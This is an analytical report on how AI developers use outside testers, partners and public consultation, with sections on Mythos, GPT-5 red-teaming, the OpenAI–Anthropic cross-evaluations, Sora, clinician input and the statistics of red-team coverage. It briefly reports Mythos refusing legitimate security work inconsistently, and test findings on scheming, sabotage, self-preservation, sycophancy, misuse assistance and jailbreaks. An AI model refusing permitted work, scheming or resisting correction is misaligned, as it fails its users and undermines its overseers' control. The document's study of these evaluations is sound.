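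Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had a similar experience. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), he emphasised that the model had found only one. According to Garrity, Mythos had reported five vulnerabilities, but three were false alarms and one was an ordinary bug. Curl is only one project, and outside firms have confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed. However, a firm can count a flaw as real even if the maintainer sees no need to fix it.

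In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities and objected that Anthropic was withholding the details. Anthropic withholds them because attackers could use flaws that nobody has patched yet. Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing: what Mythos showed us* (2026) partly supports Schneier's claim about other models. Other leading models found many of the same bugs in Cloudflare's code, but Mythos was better at combining minor flaws into a working attack and proving that it worked.

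Most of what partners found was about their own software rather than the model. The usual argument for outside feedback relies on the developer acting on it, but these findings can prevent harm even if Anthropic ignores them. A partner that repairs its software is safer against every attacker, including one using another company's model. This protection depends on whether maintainers can repair the flaws before attackers have similar tools.

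Cloudflare also reported that its copy of Mythos sometimes refused legitimate security work, even though it lacked the extra safeguards of Anthropic's public models. The model refused to look for flaws in one project, then agreed after an unrelated change to the project's set-up that left the code the same. Cloudflare concluded that these refusals were too inconsistent to be the only protection in a general release. When Cloudflare let the model write its own patches, a few fixed the original bug but broke something else.

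Anthropic later released Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes as a broadly available version that blocks security work an attacker could misuse. This fits Cloudflare's advice, but the feedback supported a decision the company had largely made already, since it had said in April that a general release would need stronger safeguards.

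Anthropic also had to choose whom to protect first. Scorah and Petras (2026), in *Anthropic Warned Big Companies About Mythos*, objected that the company had invited no civil society group or labour union and had turned to firms that profit from AI. They acknowledge the obvious reply that a cybersecurity problem needs a cybersecurity response. A union cannot patch an operating system, but it could have asked whose hospitals or payment systems should be protected first, a choice that does not require an engineer.

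### Microsoft's testing of GPT-5

Microsoft's AI Red Team attacked GPT-5's reasoning model for several weeks before its launch in August 2025. More than 70 experts worked on several checkpoints, according to the system card that miclchen quotes. Few outside groups could provide that many people.

Microsoft builds products on OpenAI's technology and was its largest investor, so it had reason to test thoroughly but was not independent. Both companies gave favourable accounts of GPT-5's safety. CyberScoop reported that an outside security firm got different results, which the firm's representative attributed to developers' other priorities, such as competing on coding and mathematics. This does not prove that Microsoft's testers were too lenient, because the firm may have attacked a different set-up, and security firms have commercial reasons to publicise flaws.

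Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology became non-exclusive in April 2026, and Microsoft has been speeding up work on its own leading models, according to CX Today. It is now OpenAI's customer, investor and rival. Developers have less reason to show an unfinished model to a rival, even though a rival has more reason to look for faults in it.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's models, with some safeguards switched off. All the models were already public, so the feedback came after release, although either company could use the findings for its next model. The tests covered cooperation with misuse, sabotage, self-preservation and sycophancy, which means flattering users or agreeing with them when they are wrong.

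Both companies found faults, but neither found a seriously misaligned model. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more likely to help with misuse, for example by giving detailed instructions for making drugs. OpenAI's o3 behaved best. VentureBeat adds that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, generally resisted jailbreaks better than ordinary chat models.

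In tests of scheming, where a model secretly works against its instructions, reasoning models had both the highest and the lowest rates, according to Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?* The average rate across all models was below 25%. The scenarios were deliberately extreme, so these rates don't predict how often a model would scheme in everyday use.

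Rival developers have the skills and computing power to test a leading model, and they don't depend on its developer for income. They would also benefit from finding something wrong, which gives them a reason to look but might make readers doubt a harsh verdict. However, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* reports that OpenAI's o3 was better aligned than Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4 in most respects, a result Anthropic had no commercial reason to exaggerate.

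Rivals that test each other's models also have a reason to soften their criticism, since each knows the other is writing a report about it. Extending the exercise to unreleased models would do more to prevent harm, but each company would then learn about the other's next product before customers did.

### The Sora protest

On November 26, 2024, a group of artists with early access to Sora, OpenAI's unreleased video generator, put a tool online that let anyone use Sora. OpenAI suspended early access about three hours later. The group had opened a connection to the model rather than leaking the model itself, so OpenAI could shut it off. Stability AI could not do the same in 2022, when someone leaked the weights of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, 12 days after the company began offering hosted access.

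*DEAR CORPORATE AI OVERLORDS*, an open letter by Elwes, Akten and colleagues, explained the protest. OpenAI had invited them to be early testers, red teamers and creative partners. They said that hundreds of artists were instead doing unpaid testing for a company worth $150 billion, while a competition would let only a few of them screen their films for minimal pay. OpenAI also had to approve every video before an artist could share it. They accused OpenAI of "art washing", or using artists to persuade the public that Sora was good for art. They did not object to AI as an artistic tool.

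OpenAI replied that participation was voluntary and that artists had no obligation to use Sora or give feedback. The company said that hundreds of artists had helped it decide which features and safeguards to work on first (Goldman, 2024, *OpenAI's Sora video tool was leaked by a group of artists*). It also pointed to free access, grants and events. André Allen Anjos, another artist in the programme, said that the protesters did not speak for most participants (Engadget, *OpenAI suspends access to Sora video generation tool after artists protest*).

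Whether such a tester is an adviser, an unpaid worker or an advertisement depends on the terms:

- **An adviser** can criticise the system, and the developer considers the criticism when it decides what to change.
- **An unpaid worker** does testing that the developer relies on and would otherwise have to pay for.
- **An advertisement** helps to sell the product by being seen to use it, while the developer controls what the public sees.

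OpenAI's reply fairly answers the charge of unpaid work, because someone who can ignore a tool without penalty is not much like an employee. But it also weakens the claim that the programme was a serious test, because if nobody has to report anything, the developer hears mainly from enthusiasts and people with a grievance. If hundreds of artists did shape the safeguards, they did valuable work, and free access to an unfinished product was modest compensation.

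The charge of advertising is the strongest, because OpenAI approved what artists could show. There could be a good reason for this, since an unfinished video generator might produce something harmful or misleading, but OpenAI could have checked for harmful videos and still let artists criticise the tool in public. The same artist could also fill all three roles by suggesting a safeguard, reporting bugs for free and appearing in a showcase.

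The protesters later gave another motive on the website Art in the Cage of Digital Reproduction. They asked why OpenAI's intellectual property should be off limits to artists if artists' copyright was not off limits to OpenAI. That dispute was about the data OpenAI used to train the model, so better pay for testers would not have settled it.

### What commercial interest does to the feedback

Commercial interest can make feedback more accurate. A company that relies on a model will quickly find out if the model breaks the company's software, and has no reason to hide this from the developer. Although Cloudflare was a partner, it publicly criticised Mythos, and its complaints about refusals and faulty patches were specific enough to be useful. However, Cloudflare also used its account to promote its security products, which it said were built for the danger it had just described.

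Testers' commercial interests distort their choice of questions even more. Glasswing's partners looked for flaws in their own software, OpenAI's business customers tried the tasks they wanted done, and Microsoft tested a product in which it had invested. None of them had a commercial reason to find out whether a model stereotypes people or gives worse answers in a minority language. Adding more customers with similar interests would not fix this.

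Early access also gives partners a head start over competitors in finding their own flaws and learning to use a new model. Singh's *The Antitrust Risks of Anthropic's Project Glasswing and the 'AI Avengers'* warns that such an exclusive group of companies could break competition law and argues for regulatory oversight. The developer also benefits from the publicity. VentureBeat reported in 2019 that some people called GPT-2's staged release a publicity stunt, and Schneier called Glasswing "a fantastic PR move". A programme can be good publicity and still prevent harm, but a developer with both aims will be tempted to choose partners whose names impress people.

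Testers may also hesitate to report anything unflattering, because the developer decides whom to invite next time. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) therefore proposed a neutral "staged release board" to choose who gets early access. Testers could then criticise a model without fear of losing their access, and the board could invite people the developer would not have thought of. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might eventually be the best place for work like Glasswing. But a developer would have to let the board choose which organisations received its most dangerous model, and would probably want a veto on security grounds.

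## Consulting clinicians, affected communities and the public

Red teamers and evaluators usually know what counts as a failure. They don't need to consult the public to know that a model shouldn't explain how to make a nerve agent. But the right answer is less clear when a user tells ChatGPT that they would rather talk to it than to real people. The model could thank them, suggest calling a friend, or ask whether they feel lonely. Someone has to decide what a good answer is before anyone can test whether the model gives it.

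In stakeholder consultation, developers ask outsiders to help with that decision. The result is a standard, such as a rule or a set of ideal answers, which the developer can train towards and test against. Experts can settle some of the questions, such as whether a message shows signs of psychosis, but others depend on people's values. OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that sets out how the company wants its models to behave. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) argues that more intelligent models won't remove the need for such a document, because intelligence alone cannot determine which trade-offs between values to make.

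Consultation is most important for the third premise, that outsiders together cover the people and uses that matter, because it can bring in people whom no developer would hire as red teamers or choose as early customers.

### Degrees of participation

In 1969 Sherry Arnstein, who wrote about public planning, described participation as a ladder with eight rungs. *Going public* (Groves, Peppin and colleagues, 2023) explains that the ladder runs from manipulation at the bottom, through consultation and partnership, to citizen control at the top. Arnstein dismissed the lower forms as tokenism because they do not redistribute power.

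*The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) draws on this ladder and nine traditions of research and design to distinguish four modes of participation: consulting, including, collaborating and owning. The table adds informing, which other scales place below consulting, and uses the example of a developer deciding when a chatbot should alert a teenager's parents.

| Degree | What outsiders do | Example |
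|---|---|---|
| Informing | Learn what the developer has decided | The developer publishes its rules |
| Consulting | Give opinions, which the developer may use | Teenagers and parents answer a survey |
| Including | Discuss options that the developer has drawn up | They meet to debate three draft rules |
| Collaborating | Help to create the options | They write draft rules with staff, who choose one |
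| Sharing power (owning) | Decide the outcome and how to reach it | A board of teenagers, parents and clinicians has the final say |

Delgado and colleagues also ask why the developer wants participation, who takes part, what form it takes and what is "on the table" for them to decide. The last question often matters most, because a thousand people who can only choose the wording of a warning have less influence than five who can decide whether the product should exist.

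Giving outsiders more power is not always better, and Delgado and colleagues do not present ownership as the right goal for every project. A public vote would be a poor way to decide whether a model may help with biological weapons. The case for sharing power is stronger when the people affected know something the developer doesn't, or when a mistake would harm them.

### How clinicians helped to change ChatGPT

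OpenAI's Global Physician Network includes nearly 300 doctors and psychologists who have practised in 60 countries. More than 170 of them helped the company change how ChatGPT responds to people in distress, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The work covered psychosis and mania, self-harm and suicide, and emotional reliance on AI, where someone becomes attached to the chatbot at the expense of their relationships or obligations.

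OpenAI first mapped potential harms and measured how often they arose. It wrote detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, describing sensitive conversations and how the model should and should not behave in them. Outside mental health and safety experts reviewed its definitions and policies. OpenAI then retrained the model, changed the product and measured the results.

Clinicians wrote ideal answers to prompts about mental health, analysed the model's answers, rated the safety of answers from different models, or gave general advice. Each of the 170 clinicians did at least one of these things, so fewer than 170 may have rated answers.

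In one of OpenAI's examples of the behaviour it wanted, a frightened user says that aircraft are targeting them and stealing their thoughts. The model acknowledges the fear but says plainly that no aircraft can steal or insert thoughts. It then offers exercises to calm the panic and suggests talking to a professional, a friend or a crisis line. Agreeing with the user might have seemed kinder while strengthening the delusion.

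Psychiatrists and psychologists graded more than 1,800 answers to difficult conversations. OpenAI also ran automated tests and estimated the change in real use:

| Area | Clinicians' grading: fall in undesired answers, compared with GPT-4o | Automated tests: answers that met OpenAI's standard, August and October versions of GPT-5 | Real use: estimated fall in answers below OpenAI's standard since August |
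|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar conditions | 39% | 27% → 92% | 65% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 52% | 77% → 91% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 42% | 50% → 97% | About 80% |

The automated results look the most impressive but need the most caution. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), language models did the grading, and the company built the tests around cases its existing models handled badly. Almost any new model would score better on a test made from its predecessor's worst answers. On two self-harm tests OpenAI already had, the gains were much smaller, from 87% to 93% and from 81% to 89%.

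The clinicians' grading is better evidence because the graders had relevant training. But the clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, an older model, so some of the improvement may have come before the October update. OpenAI also reports no comparison with a version trained without the clinicians' help, which would have shown how much difference that help made. The clinicians graded written answers, so their grades don't measure whether users fared better afterwards.

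Even a modest improvement could matter a great deal because ChatGPT has so many users. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations that explicitly indicate possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). At the same rate, that would be over 1.3 million people a week.

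OpenAI deployed the update on October 3, 2025, and said it would add emotional reliance and non-suicidal emergencies to its standard safety tests for future models. The clinicians' work can therefore affect later releases, much as red teamers' discoveries do when they are turned into repeatable tests.

### When experts disagree

Clinicians agreed on whether an answer was desirable 71% to 77% of the time, which OpenAI calls fair reliability. How good that rate is depends partly on how often they would have agreed by chance.

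Agreement of 71% is hard to interpret because OpenAI does not give the share of answers that clinicians marked as undesirable. If two clinicians each marked half of the answers as undesirable at random, they would agree 50% of the time, and 71% would be a respectable result. If they each marked only a fifth at random, they would agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), and 71% would be barely better than chance.

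The reason clinicians disagree also matters. Some of the disagreement may be error, such as a tired clinician missing a warning sign. If every answer had a correct verdict and clinicians made mistakes independently, agreement of 75% would mean that each was right about 85% of the time. A majority of three would then be right about 94% of the time, so OpenAI could get a more reliable target by having more people grade each answer.

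Clinicians may disagree about a model's answer because they have different views of good care. One might want the model to mention a crisis line at the first sign of despair, while another might worry that this would end the conversation. Adding more graders would only show which view is more common. The developer would still have to choose between following the majority, accepting both answers, and varying the answer by country or situation. If it always followed the majority, it might never adopt the view of a minority with good reasons, such as clinicians from a country where calling emergency services can bring the police.

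A score of 92% therefore means that an automated grader judged that 92% of the model's answers met OpenAI's written standard. Clinicians would not necessarily approve of the same share, because some of them would have written a different standard. Past a certain point, a higher score may only mean that the model takes one side of a professional dispute more consistently.

The graders' disagreement does not invalidate the measured improvement, because random differences between graders tend to obscure a gap between two models rather than create one. A bias shared by all the graders would be more serious. For example, they might have graded the new model's answers more generously if they could identify them, and OpenAI does not say whether it hid the models' identities.

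### The well-being council and later consultations

The clinicians in the network mostly worked on the model's answers. A smaller council advises OpenAI on its broader approach. Its role, according to OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), is to pose questions and help define healthy interactions with AI for people of all ages. Digital Watch's *OpenAI forms Expert Council to guide well-being in AI* reports that the council began with eight members from fields including psychology, psychiatry and human-computer interaction.

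OpenAI had already consulted many of the council's members informally. Individual experts helped it decide which parental controls to build first and how to tell parents that a teenager might be in distress. Their advice also changed the tone of those messages. The council now meets regularly, but OpenAI says it remains responsible for its own decisions. This is consultation in Delgado and colleagues' sense, since members can influence a decision but cannot make or block it.

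A council's membership also limits what it is likely to notice. *OpenAI unveils “wellness” council; suicide prevention expert not included* criticised that omission and observed that OpenAI initially seemed more interested in discussing ChatGPT's possible mental health benefits. The physician network can partly fill this gap. In 2026 its experts in suicide prevention, self-harm and forensic psychology advised on a feature that lets ChatGPT take account of warning signs from earlier conversations.

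OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes safety summaries, which are short factual notes that a model writes when a conversation suggests a serious risk. ChatGPT can use the note if the user later asks something that would otherwise seem harmless. Clinicians helped decide when to create a summary, how much history was relevant and how long the model should consider it. In OpenAI's tests across several conversations, safe responses improved by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52% in cases of harm to others.

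Clinicians are well placed to judge how long a sign of suicidal intent remains relevant, but less so to judge how long a company should keep a note about a user's crisis, because that is partly a question about privacy. People who have been suicidal may answer it differently from those who treat them. In its account of the feature, OpenAI credits mental health professionals but mentions no consultation with users who have been suicidal.

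OpenAI has begun to consult a wider group about young people. *Working with the American Psychological Association on youth mental health and AI* (2026) describes a meeting earlier that year that included youth representatives as well as clinicians, researchers and educators. OpenAI and the association plan to bring together teenagers, families and school psychologists to discuss how young people use AI and where existing support fails them. It is too early to say how much these groups will influence the product.

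### Asking the public to help write the rules

In 2023, Anthropic ran an early experiment called Collective Constitutional AI with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit. They asked a broadly representative sample of about 1,000 US adults what principles an AI model should follow. Participants proposed statements and voted on each other's through Polis, an online platform. The researchers turned statements with broad support across different groups of voters into a "public constitution". They then trained a model on it using Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, in which a model judges answers against written principles.

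About half of the public constitution overlapped with the one Anthropic wrote. The public version emphasized objectivity and accessibility for people with disabilities more. It remained an experiment, but Anthropic later took a principle on disability rights from this work and added it to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI gathered the views of about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, around a third of them in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English but could explain their choices in their own language.

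OpenAI gave each participant five to 20 prompts on subjects where people might reasonably disagree, with four possible answers to each. Three answers represented different opinions about how to respond, and GPT-4o wrote the fourth. Participants, who did not read the Model Spec, ranked the answers and explained why. They also scored criteria that OpenAI had written for judging the answers, and added their own.

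OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. People agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time, especially on honesty, fairness and objectivity. They disagreed mainly on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure may exaggerate the public's support for the Model Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that it had previously trained the ranking model on human preference data. The model's rankings might have matched participants' preferences because of that training, even where the Model Spec was vague or implied a different ranking.

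OpenAI tried two methods of turning the disagreements into proposed changes. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns, suggested new wording and checked whether it would bring the rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and made proposals, and a model checked whether participants' explanations supported them. The researcher noticed subtleties that the automated method missed, including that participants would want the model to recognise an indirect sign of suicidal intent. However, the second method could not be used with a million participants, because no researcher could read that many responses.

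Staff then reviewed the proposals and adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. Two secondary summaries, OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) and LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), report that OpenAI clarified that its models may produce political content for broad audiences. OpenAI did not adopt proposals to allow erotica or political content tailored to particular groups.

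These refusals are defensible because a participant who ranks four answers to one prompt is judging a single conversation, while a company has to consider what happens when millions of people can request tailored propaganda. OpenAI notes that participants judged erotica without considering children's safety or emotional reliance. Experts asked about those risks may reach the opposite conclusion. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's well-being council did so when it warned against an erotic mode for ChatGPT.

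However, OpenAI set aside some of the participants' answers because the question it had asked them was narrow. It could have told participants about the wider risks and asked again. It also didn't check the final proposals with them, so it can't be sure that it understood what they wanted. It focused on preferences that most participants shared, leaving disagreements between groups for later research.

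By March 2026, OpenAI was describing public input as one of several influences on the Model Spec. Outsiders can give input through feedback forms, public criticism and exercises like the survey. Any employee can propose a change, and a group of staff from across the company approves the final text. The company says it has made many changes because of public feedback.

The public has the most influence over the model's defaults, such as its tone, which users and developers can change anyway. OpenAI said in 2025 that it was less likely to adopt public proposals about rules that ranked higher in the Model Spec's order of priority. Rules against catastrophic harm are at the top, and there are good reasons not to settle those by survey. But users have an obvious interest in the top-level rules about which instructions a model obeys when OpenAI, a business customer and a user want different things.

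### Whom companies ask, and when

Few companies have documented their consultations as thoroughly as OpenAI. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) compares what official guidance recommends with what companies do. It draws on 56 documents from 29 governments, international bodies and civil society groups, a survey of 130 people who work on AI, and interviews with ten of them.

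Most of the organisations behind the guidance wanted participation to give affected people more power over decisions, but only 11% of the practitioners asked gave this as a reason for involving stakeholders. 58% said they wanted to understand people's needs, and 48% wanted to make the product easier to use.

Most of the companies (58%) involved typical users. Only 4% involved the general public, although 28% said their system affected the public. Some people are affected by a system without using it, such as job applicants whom an employer's software rejects. 11% of companies involved such people, while 32% said their system affected them. Companies were not significantly more likely to involve a group if they expected the system to affect it.

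Outsiders also tended to be involved late, usually to try a prototype or test whether it was easy to use. None of the ten interviewees described deciding a system's purpose with the people it would affect. Some said managers did not want to hear unwelcome answers. One had identified serious risks to a vulnerable group and said the company would respond only if bad press threatened its numbers.

Delgado and colleagues reviewed 80 academic projects that described their methods as participatory and found mostly consultation, even though they had no product to sell. All 80 let participants influence the user interface, but only eight let them influence the model itself, for example by choosing what information it used. Project leaders chose the participants in 74 of the projects. Researchers told Delgado and colleagues that short deadlines, limited funding and the pressure to publish had forced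 them to scale back their plans.

Groves and colleagues interviewed nine people working in the industry and three outside experts, mostly in late 2022, about participation in commercial AI labs. The method interviewees mentioned most often was consulting people outside the company, generally subject experts rather than members of the public. Participation took time and money, few staff had the skills for it, and it was often unclear whose job it was. One interviewee recalled being told to "go back and get a different answer" from participants.

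General-purpose models made the problem worse. Members of the public can discuss a system that screens job applications because they can imagine how it might treat them, but a model that might do almost anything is much harder to discuss usefully. One lab had tried a broad discussion of AI's benefits and harms, but felt that it lacked focus and had little impact. OpenAI's survey avoided this by showing people specific conversations. But OpenAI chose the conversations, so participants could not raise a problem that the company had not thought of.

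These studies have limits. Groves and colleagues sent 47 invitations and interviewed mainly people with an interest in participation, before most of the public work by OpenAI and Anthropic began. Kallina and colleagues recruited most of their respondents through a paid survey platform and covered many industries, so their percentages may not apply to the few companies that build the most capable models. But the finding that people outside a project rarely influence its basic decisions is fairly credible, because three studies with different methods and samples all reached it.

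### Is participation extractive or cosmetic?

Critics say this kind of participation can be extractive, when people contribute labour or knowledge and get little in return, or cosmetic, when it makes a company look accountable without changing anything. Sloane and colleagues call this "participation washing". According to Groves and colleagues, Sloane and colleagues distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice, and warn that companies may speak of justice while getting unrecognised labour from disadvantaged groups.

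Birhane and colleagues draw a related distinction between taking part to improve an algorithm's performance, to improve the process of building it, and to explore together what a community wants. Their case studies include one on language technology for African languages and another on te reo Māori, the Māori language. They suggest that including communities in such work could advance equity, but acknowledge that the resulting product could harm the same communities. For instance, recordings that help a speech system process a minority language could also help someone monitor the people who speak it.

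Some people in the industry share these worries. One person interviewed by Groves and colleagues described a company talking to "some Black people", hearing that the product was fine, and concluding that it was being fair. Staff who fear exploiting people may also avoid participation altogether if they don't think they can do it properly.

OpenAI's clinical work can partly be criticized as extractive. The company measured its models' failures in distressed users' conversations, but its account does not mention asking people who have experienced psychosis or suicidal thoughts to help judge the new answers. Clinicians can speak for their patients' safety, but patients might care about different things, such as whether an answer sounds condescending. It is harder to criticize the work as cosmetic, because clinicians wrote answers, graded the results and found fewer bad ones.

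The main argument for limited participation is that without it, staff would usually decide alone. One of Delgado and colleagues' interviewees admitted that "participatory" sometimes meant two hours of a person's time, but thought this was better than nothing. That is often true. For example, a parent can point out in a few minutes that an alert about their child sounds accusing, and the developer can fix it the same day.

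Consultation can make a bad decision harder to challenge. A company that has surveyed 1,000 people can answer its critics by citing the survey, even if the respondents had no chance to question the decision. Developers can reduce this risk with little effort by publishing what they asked, what people said, and which requests they refused and why. OpenAI published its survey data and explained some of its refusals, so anyone who thinks the company misread the public can check the data. Participants had no say in the result, but outsiders can at least see where the company overruled them.

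## Whether outside testers can find bias and rare harms

Consultation can help a developer decide how a system should treat people, but someone still has to check that it treats them that way. The third premise of the argument for outside feedback is that outsiders together cover the people and uses that matter. Outsiders find biased answers easily, but they have a much harder time showing, before release, that a system treats groups equally or that a serious failure is rare enough to tolerate.

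### One biased answer or a pattern

In November 2024, 54 experts from nine Asian countries, in fields such as linguistics and sociology, met in Singapore to look for cultural bias in four language models. One tester asked a model for a dialogue between three Singaporean prisoners convicted of gambling, drunkenness and drug use, with a suitable name for each man. The model called the gambler Kok Wei, the drunk Siva and the drug user Razif, which are Chinese, Indian and Malay names respectively. The tester flagged the answer for repeating racial stereotypes about vice, according to the *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) by IMDA, the Singaporean government agency that ran the event.

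One such answer shows that the model can produce the stereotype, but not that it tends to. A model that assigned one name from each ethnic group to the crimes at random would match the stereotype one time in six. A tester looking for a pattern would have to run the same request many times and count how often each kind of name went with each crime. If the stereotyped combination came up 25 times in 60, instead of the ten or so expected by chance, the model would almost certainly be biased.

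Other biases can't be seen in a single answer. When a model advises an employer to reject a job applicant, that advice may be reasonable. The bias appears only if the same application repeatedly does better under a different name. A tester who is looking for bad answers would miss it.

### What a clean result can rule out

The size of a test limits what it can rule out. Suppose 100 outside testers each hold 50 conversations with a new model, and none of the 5,000 conversations contains a failure.

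If the model fails in a share *p* of conversations, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* independent conversations is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. It drops to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, which is called the rule of three. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* explains that medical researchers use this rule when nobody in a trial has suffered a particular side effect. If testers see no failure in 5,000 conversations, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/5,000, or 0.06%. The true rate may be zero, but the test cannot rule out 0.06%, which would mean 600,000 failures in a billion conversations.

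The bound is much weaker for a small group. If only 100 of the conversations concern people with a particular disability, the upper bound on the failure rate for that group is 3/100, or 3%.

One tester's conversations also tend to resemble each other, because people have habits and favourite topics. Statisticians approximately correct for this by dividing the number of conversations by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number per tester and *ρ* is the correlation between them. With 50 conversations per tester and a correlation of 0.2, the divisor is 10.8, so the 5,000 conversations provide only about as much information as 463 independent ones.

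| What the testers did | Effective number of conversations | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 independent conversations | 5,000 | 0.06% |
| Only 100 of them concerned one group | 100 (for that group) | 3% |
| Each tester's conversations resembled one another | About 463 | About 0.65% |

Asking the same testers to work longer would barely help. At a correlation of 0.2, each person can contribute at most the equivalent of five independent conversations (1/0.2), so 100 testers could never contribute more than 500. If 200 testers held 25 conversations each, the total would still be 5,000, but it would be equivalent to about 862 independent conversations.

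Measuring bias takes even more data, because the tester has to compare two rates. If a model makes errors for 5% of one group and 7% of another, a test would need roughly 2,200 cases from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Testing one task and one pair of groups would therefore take up nearly the whole campaign. Rarer errors need larger samples still. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that distinguishing a 1% rate from a 0.5% rate takes about 4,670 prompts on each side of the comparison. But a few dozen cases per group would usually reveal a gap as large as 5% against 35%.

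Readers often can't do these calculations for real models because developers leave out the necessary numbers. Kaur reviewed nine public documents from leading developers and found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials. Even exact numbers can be hard to use. Anthropic reported that its Claude 2 model had given a harmful response to four of 328 test prompts. It had sampled five answers to each prompt but did not say how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful, so readers can't work out how often a user would have received a harmful answer.

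### Why skilled testers find more than these figures suggest

The rule of three applies only when testers choose conversations at random, which good testers don't do. They start where they expect a failure, notice what nearly worked and try a variation. The UK's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours of expert work, while millions of randomly chosen conversations might not have contained one.

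Searching this way cannot estimate how often a problem occurs. If an expert gets a biased answer in 30 of 50 attempts, that does not mean 60% of users will get one. If the expert gets no biased answer in 50 attempts, those attempts are not 50 independent pieces of evidence. Kaur argues that an expert who adapts each attempt to the previous one has run a single trial, however many prompts it took.

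A single trial by a good team can still provide strong evidence. Suppose a team would break 90% of dangerous models but only 10% of acceptable ones. It would then be nine times as likely to fail against an acceptable model as against a dangerous one. Kaur calculates that a fixed list of prompts would need about 4,400 entries to provide equally strong evidence that a model's failure rate was 0.05% rather than 0.1%.

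A developer can only know how good a team of outside testers is by trying the team on a model already known to be dangerous. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their testers find the danger. So when testers find nothing in a new model, the public can't tell whether the model was safe or the testers weren't good enough.

Testers may also ask for different things than users do. Kaur compared two popular sets of hostile test prompts with 9,089 real user queries, and found that the test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. This difference is a serious problem when testing for bias, which can appear in an ordinary request for a story or career advice, but less of a problem when testing for deliberate misuse, since hostile prompts are supposed to resemble attacks.

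In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) found a similar mismatch at Google DeepMind. They grouped red teamers' dialogues by subject, together with real conversations in which users had flagged a problem. About 30% of the flagged conversations were mainly about advice and recommendations, compared with about 1% of the dialogues from their own red teaming, which concentrated on subjects such as stereotypes and medicine. Users' complaints also miss some problems, since someone given worse advice because of their ethnicity usually can't see the better advice another person got.

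### Who does the testing

GPT-4's red teamers tended to have ties to English-speaking Western countries. They also tended to be highly educated or have industry experience, because OpenAI chose them for their expertise. *GPT-4 Technical Report* acknowledges that these backgrounds probably affected how they interpreted risks and how they probed the model's politics and values. GPT-4o's testers were more varied, but only a little over 100 people covered 45 languages, so many of the languages probably had very few speakers among them. Majumdar and colleagues note that most red teaming still covers only English.

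Before the Singapore challenge, participants collected examples of bias from their own countries and voted on which kinds mattered most. Indian participants chose caste, which was not a category in the American benchmark the organisers had started from. Vietnamese participants pointed out that age prejudice in their country tends to favour older people. A tester who knew only the American categories might not have checked for caste bias and might have checked for age bias in the wrong direction.

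The participants then imitated ordinary users rather than attackers. They flagged 2,209 answers as biased, and trained annotators accepted 1,335 of them. In 86% of the accepted cases, the participants needed only one prompt to get the biased answer.

| Language of the test | Answers flagged | Accepted as biased | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 829 | 408 | 49.2% |
| Regional languages | 1,380 | 927 | 67.2% |

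The second row is poor evidence for IMDA's interpretation that it suggests models' safeguards are weaker in languages other than English, though that may well be true. The figures are shares of the answers that testers flagged, so they depend on how readily testers flagged answers and how strict the annotators were. Different people annotated the English and regional answers. A comparison would need the rate of bias across all answers, which nobody recorded.

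The design also encouraged testers to find as many examples as possible by awarding points for each success. Some of their prompts forced the model to choose between two groups. IMDA suspects that the model sometimes picked whichever group came first, and suggests reversing the order to check. It calls its results indicative and discloses most of these limits.

Two of the models, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1, were already public, so the exercise came too late to affect their launch. Its organisers have since moved to another subject. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) describes a later round in which more than 80 participants from 14 countries tested whether AI apps leak data.

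Some researchers recruit the targets of a stereotype to test AI models for it. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) recruited 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside Seoul, who face a widespread prejudice that they are less capable than graduates of elite universities in the capital. In sessions of about 45 minutes, the participants made 82 attempts to draw this prejudice out of the model and judged 52 of them successful. One participant, a private tutor who had heard that parents in a certain area wanted only tutors from prestigious universities, had the model play a parent who interviews a tutor and then disparages the tutor to a friend.

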